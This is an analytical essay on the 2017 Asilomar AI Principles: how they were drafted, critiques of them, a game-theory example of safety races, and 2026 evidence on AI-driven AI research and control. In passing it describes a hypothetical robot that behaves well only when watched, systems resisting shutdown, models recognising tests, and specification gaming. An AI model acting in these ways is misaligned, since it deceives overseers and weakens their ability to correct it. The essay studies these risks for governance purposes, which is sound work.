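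The organisers' records suggest that about 160 people took part. Conn names 156, in the caption to a group photograph and a list of those who missed it, and marks one more person in the photograph with a question mark. Two of the speakers, Hassabis and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, are on neither list. Two later publications give figures about six times as high. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018), a critique from the Federation of German Scientists, gives almost 1,000, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) gives over 1,000. These may be counts of signatories rather than attendees, since Bartosch and colleagues also report that more than 1,000 AI researchers signed within six weeks.

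The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers read earlier reports on AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage it, and looked for overlaps to turn into principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list, added several principles and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90 percent supported, so if all 160 people answered, 17 could block a principle.

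Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, liked this method. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he compares the result to a meta-analysis of the lists that Stanford, IEEE and the White House had already produced. The blogger Scott Alexander was less impressed. His Slate Star Codex post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes a lunch session at which each table debated the wording of what he considered mostly "generic platitudes". Some people rolled their eyes, while others reportedly "did everything short of come to blows". The organisers discouraged participants from reporting who said what, so outsiders cannot trace how a particular phrase entered the principles.

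More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now lists 5,720 signatures. An earlier count found about 3,500 signatures, roughly a third of them from AI and robotics researchers.

### The meeting of 1975

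Asilomar was already known for a meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. As Blue and Hogan recount, some biologists feared that such work might create a dangerous organism, and in 1974 a committee under Berg called for a pause. In February 1975, 140 scientists met at Asilomar, with a few lawyers and journalists, to decide how the research could resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain new organisms. The next year the US National Institutes of Health included such barriers in its guidelines for funding the research.

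Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017) that he expected people to rank the 2017 conference with the 1975 one within a decade. The two conferences resemble each other mostly in their setting. Berg's colleagues had stopped work before they met in 1975, they discussed experiments they understood, and a funder later made their advice partly binding. The AI researchers did not stop their work before meeting, and some of their principles concern machines that nobody knew how to build.

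Berg later warned that this kind of self-government works only while publicly funded scientists lead a field, before corporate scientists come to dominate it. Veterans of the 1975 meeting held a reunion in 2000, where those present agreed that the original model no longer suited new technologies, partly because of commercial interests. By 2017 companies already did much of the leading AI research, and people from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Apple were at Asilomar. The name has still kept its appeal. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met there to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, and the organisers published their own principles, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026).

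### The list

| Group | No. | Principle | In short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1 | Research goal | Aim for beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
| | 2 | Research funding | Pay for research on beneficial use as well as on AI itself |
| | 3 | Science-policy link | Keep up a healthy exchange with policymakers |
| | 4 | Research culture | Foster cooperation, trust and transparency |
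| | 5 | Race avoidance | Cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards |
| Ethics and values | 6 | Safety | Keep systems safe and secure throughout their lives, verifiably where feasible |
| | 7 | Failure transparency | Make it possible to find out why a system caused harm |
| | 8 | Judicial transparency | Give explanations that a competent human can audit when AI takes part in court decisions |
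| | 9 | Responsibility | Accept that designers have a responsibility for the moral effects of advanced AI |
| | 10 | Value alignment | Ensure that highly autonomous systems agree with human values |
| | 11 | Human values | Respect dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| | 12 | Personal privacy | Let people access, manage and control the data they generate |
| | 13 | Liberty and privacy | Do not use personal data to curtail liberty unreasonably |
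| | 14 | Shared benefit | Benefit and empower as many people as possible |
| | 15 | Shared prosperity | Share the wealth AI creates with all humanity |
| | 16 | Human control | Let humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions |
| | 17 | Non-subversion | Use the power of advanced AI to improve civic processes, not subvert them |
| | 18 | AI arms race | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
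| Longer-term issues | 19 | Capability caution | Avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI |
| | 20 | Importance | Plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match |
| | 21 | Risks | Match planning and mitigation to the expected impact |
| | 22 | Recursive self-improvement | Put strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly |
| | 23 | Common good | Develop superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and for all humanity |

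Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles although he felt "a little bit torn". In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he points out that many of them would apply equally to biotechnology or pesticides. This is true of the principle on risks, for example, but not of those on value alignment or self-improvement, because pesticides have no goals and do not design their successors.

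### Aligning goals and delegating decisions

Principle 10 is the most demanding on the list for developers. It covers a system's goals as well as its behaviour, and it applies "throughout their operation". The warehouse robot that takes a short cut only when its supervisor is away would fail this principle because its goal is wrong, even though it behaves well when she is watching. So would a robot that passed every test before release and then changed as it learned. To comply, a developer would have to assure people of a system's goals, and in 2017 nobody could do that for a system that learns. According to Slate Star Codex, the technical people at the conference thought that a system could treat its reward as evidence of what people want, which is the idea behind *The Off-Switch Game*. But they expected this to require rebuilding reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward,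 from the ground up.

Three phrases in principle 10 are open to interpretation. A developer can decide that its product is not "highly autonomous". Francesca Rossi of IBM, who signed the principles, would have extended this one to systems that advise a person who makes the final decision, with good reason, since a doctor who accepts every recommendation has handed over the decision in practice. "Can be assured" does not specify who must be satisfied. And, as Yampolskiy pointed out, people do not agree on "human values" and change their minds about them over time.

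Principle 16, on human control, is much easier to satisfy. Humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", for objectives that humans have chosen. A company complies if somebody there decides to delegate. Weld mentions Knight Capital, an American firm whose automated trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. People at the firm had chosen both the objective and to let a machine trade, so Knight Capital could claim to have met the principle throughout. Weld concluded that immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on how much it can do and what constrains it.

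The wording also doesn't specify which humans choose, so they could be the developer's executives or the people affected by the decisions. Lin defended some flexibility because the right amount of control depends on the decision, and a driverless car would be useless if it had to ask before braking. But the principle covers only handing decisions over and doesn't address taking them back. None of the 23 principles provides for an off switch or a system that accepts correction, although several people who had worked on that problem were at the conference.

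### Why companies might race anyway

Under Principle 5, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". A developer who took this seriously would share test methods and accident reports with rivals, and might agree with them not to release anything before certain tests were complete. But a developer could also join the Partnership on AI and claim that membership alone met the principle. Bartosch and colleagues found a more basic problem, that the safety standards did not exist yet. The first standards from IEEE's ethics initiative were still years away.

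An example with invented numbers shows why companies race. Suppose two companies are equally close to building a system worth 100 to whichever finishes first. Safety tests take several months, so a company that skips them beats one that runs them. If both test or both skip testing, each has an even chance of winning. An untested system has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident that destroys the prize and costs each company 50.

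| | B runs the tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the tests | A 50, B 50 | A −10, B 70 |
| A skips the tests | A 70, B −10 | A 30, B 30 |

A expects more if it skips the tests, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip them and expect 30, although each could expect 50 if both ran them. Signing a principle does not change these numbers, but a penalty of more than 40 for skipping the tests would make running them the better choice, whatever the rival did.

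*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes people who saw the problem. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought the principle would be hard to enforce unless people accepted it. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called cutting corners selfish, which is fair but does not help a company that expects its rival to be selfish. John Havens, who directed IEEE's ethics initiative, argued that working through safety standards leads to better products and more trust. If he is right, running the tests makes winning the race more valuable, and the race is less dangerous than the table suggests. His argument is more plausible for a care robot, which buyers can compare with others, than for a system that might put the first company to build it far ahead of all its rivals.

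### One sentence, opposite reasons

Under principle 19, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts do not agree on what those limits are. Weld and Yampolskiy both signed it. Yampolskiy took it to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that, much as cryptographers assume the worst about an attacker. Weld agreed that scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions about anything. But he thought the sentence implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, which bothered him because he considered that concern a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI.

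In *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), Guruduth Banavar of IBM opposed assumptions about limits because he did not want anyone to restrict how advanced AI could become, and Rossi saw no limit to what people and AI could do together. Conn's own interpretation, that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits, is close to Yampolskiy's. Strictly, it conflicts with the principle, because assuming there are no limits is also a strong assumption about limits.

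A 90 percent rule tends to produce sentences like this. Suppose that of 100 voters, 40 think like Yampolskiy, 40 think like Weld and 20 are undecided. "Developers should prepare now for superhuman AI" might win 60 votes, from the first group and the undecided, and "Superhuman AI is a distraction" would do no better. "Avoid strong assumptions" could win all 100. Only the last could pass, although either of the others would have given developers more guidance on what to do.

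Principle 19 therefore requires little of developers. A company would breach it by leaving out a precaution because it assumed that AI could never match a person. But the company could still assume that human-level AI was 50 years away, because that is an assumption about timing rather than about the limits of AI. The White House's judgement that AGI was "very unlikely" within 20 years is compatible with the principle for the same reason.

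The vote made it easier for others to study AI safety openly, though it gave companies no guidance. In 2015 prominent researchers were still comparing the subject to overpopulation on Mars. Slate Star Codex retells a story from one of the talks about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his work on AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was doing the same. In the vote, two years after the Puerto Rico conference, at least nine in ten of a group that included many sceptics would not rule out very capable AI.

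The rule did not weaken every principle equally. Most of the 23 use "should", and only the three on liberty and privacy, risks, and recursive self-improvement use "must". The last two are in the longer-term group. Participants may have found it easier to accept a strict duty for systems that did not yet exist than for products already on sale.

### How much care is "commensurate"?

How much principles 20 and 21 require depends on the word "commensurate". Principle 20 calls for advanced AI to be given "commensurate care and resources", and principle 21 calls for its risks, especially catastrophic ones, to be met with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". To comply with principle 20, a developer would have to plan for advanced AI and spend something on the plan. Yampolskiy thought it impossible to over-prepare, whereas Weld could cite the word "could" in principle 20 to justify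 spending very little. Bartosch and colleagues objected that the principle does not address whether anyone may cause so profound a change.

Principle 21 comes closer to a rule because a company could try to calculate expected impact by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Lin feared that the enormous harm in a global catastrophe would make the calculation unworkable. His example was a 0.000001 percent chance of a disaster that threatens everyone in the world. For the 2017 population of about 7.5 billion, that gives 75 expected deaths, an ordinary number for a safety engineer. The result becomes unmanageable only if the planner also counts people not yet born. With a million billion future people, the same probability gives 10 million expected deaths. The principle does not specify whom to count, so two honest developers could reach budgets that differ by a factor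 of more than 100,000.

Soares also criticised principle 21 in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017). He thought attention should be proportional to how much good it would do, not to the size of the risk. For example, if one risk has 1,000 expected deaths and no known way to reduce it, while another has 100 and a known remedy that would halve it, the next dollar should go to the second. Unlike principle 21, Jones's estimate of how much to spend on AI risk accounts for how much good the spending would do.

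Soares also offered a version with "more teeth". It states that machines that can learn and plan across many areas at least as well as humans pose "enormous global accident risks" if developers mishandle them, and that building them calls for extraordinary care. This version would not have given developers a number either, but it makes a claim that people could dispute, which is probably why a sentence like it could not have won 90 percent support. Weld endorsed principle 21 but was uneasy about even a much fainter hint that AI might threaten human survival.

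### Systems that improve or copy themselves

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid growth in their quality or number. It is the only one of the 23 principles to single out a kind of system for such measures. A developer would first have to recognise that its system was of this kind, and then restrict it much more tightly than its other products, for instance by testing it in isolation and requiring a person to approve each new version.

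The loosest word in Principle 22 is "designed". A laboratory might build a model to write software and then use it to write the software for the next model. People and machines together would be producing rapid improvement, but the laboratory could fairly say that it had designed a programming assistant. IEEE's committee had avoided this gap a few weeks earlier by proposing a special review whenever a system "rapidly improves itself", whatever its designers intended. Neither text quantifies "rapidly" or "strict". Principle 22 also does not name anyone to impose the measures, so the developer would decide how strict they should be.

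### Superintelligence for everyone

Principle 23 clearly derives from the "common good principle" that Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*, under which people should develop superintelligence only to benefit humanity as a whole and to serve ethical ideals that are widely held. The Asilomar version reverses the two conditions and adds that the benefit should go to everyone "rather than one state or organization". IEEE's committee had used the part about benefiting everyone in December 2016.

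The addition makes the principle sound stricter by naming who might violate it, but it does not forbid a single state or company from building or owning a superintelligence, provided that the purpose is everyone's benefit. A developer could comply by stating such a purpose, as OpenAI had already done in 2015. A stronger commitment would be one that others could check. For example, Bostrom suggested that a company could promise to share with all humanity any profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. He thought that a vague principle was a reasonable start, but that somebody would eventually have to turn it into specific requirements and then into law, which the Asilomar participants did not do.

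Lin called principle 23 perhaps the most ambitious of all, and asked whose ethics developers should follow if there turned out to be no common set. More seriously, the principle sets conditions on the purpose of a superintelligence but none on its safety, so a system that its makers built with the best intentions and could not control would satisfy it. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from September 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely, and strong public support.

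### Who was not in the room

In the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), the two academics, who study new technologies, argued for giving the public a say. Stilgoe argued that when scientists gather to assess risks, they frame them as problems for scientists to solve. In debates on superintelligence, he said, the answer is usually "more AI not less AI", supplied by engineers. Maynard had met technologists who worried about AI's dangers but did not want to tell the public, in case people tried to stop their research. He thought this short-sighted, since people get angry when they discover a hidden danger, and objections are easier to deal with early. Maynard knew the process first-hand, as the organisers' photograph lists him among the participants.

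The institute did invite comments, but only once the 23 principles were final, so comments could not change them. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to articles on individual principles, where readers could post their views, and anyone could sign the principles. IEEE revised its draft after the public had commented. Some of those commenters wanted a kill switch and unbiased outside checks, neither of which is on the Asilomar list. Their requests suggest what the Asilomar organisers might have heard if they had asked earlier, though they don't prove that the public would have written a better text.

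Most participants came from the United States and Europe. Slate Star Codex reports that they realised they lacked contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, whom they might need if a race began. A promise not to cut corners is of limited use if some likely competitors did not make it.

### Hibbard's refusal to sign

Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI ethics and attended the Puerto Rico conference, was not at Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he explains why he would not sign. The principles call for explanations only when a system has caused harm or been involved in a court case. Hibbard expected that advanced systems would affect people in ways too subtle for them to notice. For example, a talking companion could slowly shift its owner's political opinions without any visible accident, so nobody would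 think to ask for an explanation. He wanted the makers of every advanced system to publish its purpose and how it works.

Hibbard answered two objections to openness. The first was that published methods would help criminals. He replied that respectable companies also hide misconduct in secret software, as Volkswagen had done to cheat emissions tests, and that governments could detect secret AI projects by their use of electricity, processors and data. The second was that companies would lose their competitive advantage, to which he replied that the stakes for humanity were higher.

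Hibbard was right about the gap, which the accident logs in IEEE 7001 share. The first half of his remedy, publishing a system's purpose, is easy, and IEEE's draft had proposed something similar in its register of goals and rewards. The second half, publishing the means, is harder to defend for a large neural network. The public would learn little from the complete network, because even its makers cannot fully interpret it, and anyone with enough skill could use it to retrain the system without its safeguards. Weld shared part of Hibbard's concern and regretted that the conference had not spent more time on getting machines to explain what they have learned.

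### Longtermism and industry

Blue and Hogan argue more broadly that the conference promoted longtermism, the view that preventing catastrophes for people in the distant future is a leading moral priority. They also argue that the process excluded the public and strengthened the industry's control over how society governs AI. In their view, speculation about future machines drew attention away from already well-documented harms, such as surveillance, racism and poor working conditions.

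The first charge has some support. Two of the conference's five half-day sessions were about human-level AI or superintelligence, and in Slate Star Codex's view, the organisers had placed the subject between more conventional ones so that researchers could come without embarrassment. Weld also wanted a fuller discussion of nearer-term risks. But the principles are less one-sided than Blue and Hogan suggest. Only five are about the longer term, and others deal with privacy, courts, weapons and the sharing of wealth.

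Blue and Hogan also wrongly list Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, among the people conspicuously absent, although she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another critic, spoke on a panel, as did representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. The other five scholars they name are not in the organisers' lists, so the criticism that participation was narrow is weaker but still holds.

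The evidence on industry influence is mixed. Employees of Google, Microsoft and IBM sat on the scientific committee, Musk was among the sponsors, and nothing in the 23 principles would have forced a company to delay a product. But the institute has not acted on the industry's behalf since. In March 2023 it quoted principle 20 in an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months, a request that Blue and Hogan themselves say conflicts with the companies' pursuit of profit.

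Bartosch and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism, that the list takes the danger of very capable AI too lightly. They want states to agree on red lines before anyone builds such a system. They blame principle 19 for avoiding red lines, but this misreads the principle, which is about what AI could do, not what people should allow it to do. They are right, though, that no principle on the list names anything developers must never build.

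### Nobody to enforce it

The hardest criticism to answer is that the principles lack enforcement, and some signatories agreed with it. Lin said norms were much better than nothing, but that if they were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride". Bartosch and colleagues considered cases where the principles conflicted with an employer's profits or a government's idea of national security. An employee who insisted on cooperation and openness might lose their job or even go to prison, while the employer would face no penalty for ignoring a voluntary text.

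Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher and signatory, anticipated such complaints, calling the principles "just a start" and a work in progress. The 1975 recommendations were also only advice until a funder adopted them. The funders at Asilomar in 2017 had much less leverage. Open Philanthropy and Musk could attach conditions to grants for safety research, but the recipients were not the people most likely to neglect safety, and the large companies paid for their own work.

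The Future of Life Institute no longer relies on voluntary cooperation. *Our Position on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2024) states that companies are developing the most advanced AI in an "unsafe and unaccountable manner". The institute now argues on its website that competition is already forcing developers to cut corners, contrary to principle 5, and that "we need laws to keep us safe".

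## How far the documents dealt with long-run control

Drafters can deal with a control problem at three levels. First, they can name the problem, for instance by warning that a capable system may resist shutdown. Second, they can state a goal, such as that people should always be able to switch the system off. Designers can agree with a warning or a goal without changing how they work. Third, drafters can give designers something to do or test, such as pressing the switch at 100 random moments in a closed environment and postponing the release if the system ever fails to stop.

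### Six questions, seven cases

In the table, "task" means something a designer could have done or tested in 2016. "Research" means work for researchers that product teams could not yet use. Where a case covers several texts, the table gives the highest level any of them reached.

| Case | Getting the objective right | Correction and shutdown | Understanding and checking | Self-improvement | Competition | Who checks |
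|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises, 2014–2016 | None | Goal | Goal | None | Goal | Goal |
| Open letter and research priorities, 2015 | Research | Research | Research | Research | None | Named |
| BS 8611, 2016 | None | Task | Goal | None | None | None |
| Washington, Brussels and Tokyo, 2016–2017 | Research | Task | Goal | Research | Named | Goal |
| IEEE draft, other chapters, 2016 | Task | Goal | Task | None | None | Goal |
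| IEEE chapter on superintelligence, 2016 | Research | Task | Goal | Task | Goal | Task |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Goal | None | Goal | Goal | Goal | None |

Some of these ratings are close calls. BSI told designers to verify why a robot made a decision, which counts as a goal rather than a task because nobody had a method for doing this with a system that learns. IEEE's committee on superintelligence had no method for building a corrigible system either, but it gets the higher rating because it also told organisations to hold a special review if a system failed to be corrigible, and a team can test for that failure. The companies' rating for "who checks" is generous, since it rests largely on a board whose members DeepMind would not name.

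Only seven of the 42 ratings are tasks for designers, and most of these are in areas where engineers already had some practice, such as emergency stops and record-keeping. The tasks under correction are mainly for machines that do not resist being corrected. A safe state, a kill switch and a sandbox test all help with a robot that has broken down or learned unwanted behavior. Only the 2015 research agenda and IEEE's chapter dealt with a system that has a reason to keep people from switching it off, and people from the same small research community worked on both.

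The only question that all seven cases address is how to understand and check AI systems. Explanations are useful to a bank's customers, accident investigators and people worried about superintelligence, so drafters could ask for them without deciding which group mattered most. None of the cases sets a task concerning competition. Ending a race between AI developers requires rivals to cooperate, whereas a designer can install an off switch alone.

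The Asilomar list sets four goals but no tasks, as one would expect when nine in ten participants had to accept each sentence. IEEE's committee could be more specific because its members did not all have to agree and nobody had to follow their advice. Thousands of people signed the Asilomar list, but IEEE dropped the committee's chapter from its final edition.

### Two counts of a larger group

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) searched 27 sets of principles for ten topics and found that most sets did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Thirteen of the sets came from universities, non-profits and similar bodies, ten from companies and four from governments.

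The researchers picked a few keywords for each topic by hand, then extended the list with word2vec. This program turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, here in news articles. Words used in similar ways get lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. For two-number lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. The researchers ranked other words by their similarity to each keyword and kept those above the first word with an obviously different meaning. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness".

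A topic counted as covered if it had at least one hit, so a set with hits on eight of the ten topics scored 80 percent. Only one set covered all ten.

This method detects vocabulary, so it can show at most that a document names a problem. The starting keywords for the AGI topic were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". A company's promise never to release a system it could not correct would not have counted as covering the topic, although dismissing superintelligence as a fantasy would have. The Asilomar principle on self-improvement contains none of the three terms. "Human control" was a keyword for safety, so the Asilomar principle of that name counted towards safety even though a company can satisfy it just by deciding to delegate. Zeng and colleagues noticed some of these problems themselves, for instance that "self-improvement" is a danger in the Asilomar list but a duty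 of AI researchers in a Japanese society's guidelines.

The sample also left out the documents with the most material on control in practice. Zeng and colleagues excluded technical standards and robot principles, and they took only the general principles from IEEE's second draft, leaving out its chapter on superintelligence. Their main finding probably still holds, because a set that never mentions AGI or superintelligence is unlikely to contain much about controlling them.

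*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) used a stricter test. It counted a topic only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they consisted of brief mentions.

| Topic | Guidelines that discuss it, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 16 |
| Human oversight, control and auditing | 12 |
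| Explainability | 10 |
| Certification of products | 4 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 3 |

Hagendorff observed that the most common topics were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them. The seven cases fit this pattern too, which helps explain why control of very capable systems came up less often.

However, the figure of 12 is a poor guide to long-run control because it also includes auditing and ordinary supervision. An earlier version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) shows how individual documents scored. It marks the Asilomar list as covering human oversight but not IEEE's 2016 draft, although only the IEEE draft calls for systems that people can shut down and modify.

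Hagendorff's table has no row for AGI, and he wrongly states that the guidelines do not discuss it. The sample includes the White House report, the Asilomar list, the IEEE draft with its chapter on superintelligence, and OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI. In 2019 Hagendorff called the supposed silence about malevolent AGI and existential threats the most striking omission of all. In the published version he thought it could be justified because the technology was "purely speculative", though he accepted that guidelines might discuss bans on some lines of research. He also suggested that people without technical experience tended to be the ones who feared superintelligence, but Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, is a counterexample.

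### Did the long-term clauses distract from present harms?

The first argument for leaving out clauses on long-run control is that committees, journalists and legislators can deal with only so many issues. In 2017 faulty software was already depriving people of loans, jobs and sometimes their liberty, whereas no superintelligence had harmed anyone. The remedies also differ, since a person wrongly refused a loan needs a right of appeal, which research on corrigibility will not provide. Blue and Hogan accused the Asilomar conference in particular of distracting from present harms.

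Experiments can test part of the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This is good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about funders with fixed budgets or parliamentary committees with limited time for AI, who may have to choose between the two.

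Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, thought the two camps were wrong to treat each other as opponents. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), he called them "presentists" and "futurists", and argued that a more important division lay between researchers who build AI because it interests them and those who want it to benefit society. He thought both camps would gain from social norms, technical research and policies that favoured the latter group. He admitted that campaigners would often do better to talk about near-term AI, because more people cared about it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), also called the divide a mistake and wanted more attention to the connections between the two sets of concerns.

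Specification error is the best example of a connection between current and more capable systems. A model that deletes the accounts of people with rare first names and a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again have the same fault, since both do well on a measure that their designers thought would represent what they wanted. Learning to find such faults in a fraud detector teaches something useful for more capable systems. Outside inspection is another connection, because it needs trained inspectors and a right of access whatever the system does.

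Methods for finding present harms are unreliable for a system that behaves differently when people are watching. An auditor can test a loan model by feeding it thousands of applications and comparing the results, because nothing would lead the model to treat them differently from real ones. The same method would pass a warehouse robot that takes a short cut only when the supervisor is away. Documents that dealt only with present harms would have covered much of what long-run control requires, but they would have left out resistance to correction, which makes long-run control a separate problem.

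Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" described the disagreement at all. They separated four things that the labels combine: how capable the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are and how extreme they could be. Face recognition, for example, already exists, but a government could use it to entrench itself for generations. The Asilomar list confuses these things by placing its principle on catastrophic risks under "longer-term issues", although a catastrophe could happen before superintelligence. The White House similarly used its estimate that AGI was decades away to justify giving extreme risks little weight in current policy.

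### Self-improvement in 2026

The clauses on self-improvement seemed the most remote in 2017, but companies now publish figures on the subject. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company said it had not reached that point. A developer who read the Asilomar principle in this strict sense could conclude that it did not yet apply to anyone.

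AI models do a growing share of AI research and development. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should know how much of each company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) put the figure in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, "leading" means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own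 models, so its accuracy depends on how well Claude can judge its own contribution.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On a simple reading, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

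IEEE's committee did not define "rapidly" in its trigger for a special review, so whether these figures called for one depended on how a company read the word. If a company had taken it to mean one and a half times the earlier pace, METR's main estimate would have triggered a review, but the estimate of 1.4 would not have.

Even when a threshold is written down, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had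 probably been crossed by November, and that the size of the speed-up surprised METR's team.

Google DeepMind's statements about AI building itself differ. In October the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That same month Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that researchers and models were now building the next version together, as 凤凰网 reported in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026). By late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Kavukcuoglu was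 evidently using the term for any help that models give in building their successors. Several companies have begun recursive self-improvement in that sense, but none has in Anthropic's strict sense.

The drafters were right to single out self-improvement, years before any company had figures on it to report, but they did not foresee the form it would take. The Asilomar and IEEE clauses cover a system that improves itself. In practice, people and models at a company improve the next system together, one code change at a time, so there is no obvious point at which a rule about "a system" begins to apply. The White House's plan to track milestones was better suited to gradual change, but its suggested milestones were tasks such as housecleaning and translation, and did not include the share of AI research done by AI.

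The IEEE committee proposed fixing the triggers in advance but gave no numbers, and companies have started to propose some. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that each cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One difficulty is that the measure excludes the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code,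 so a model could become much more capable without coming any closer to the limit.

### Can anyone give the assurance?

The Asilomar participants and IEEE's committee wanted developers to be sure of their systems, and the 2015 research agenda had expressed hope for mathematical proof in at least some cases.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from probabilities instead. Anthropic claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment across its models' behaviour is "very unlikely". Its reasons include its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones and its test results. It also lists ways it could be wrong. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which is the problem of the warehouse robot. Abilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as models grow, a possibility that IEEE's committee told teams in 2016 to plan for.

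In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

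An assurance of safety that depends on an AI system's limited ability stops holding as the system becomes more capable. It is also far from what IEEE's committee meant by "safe by design".

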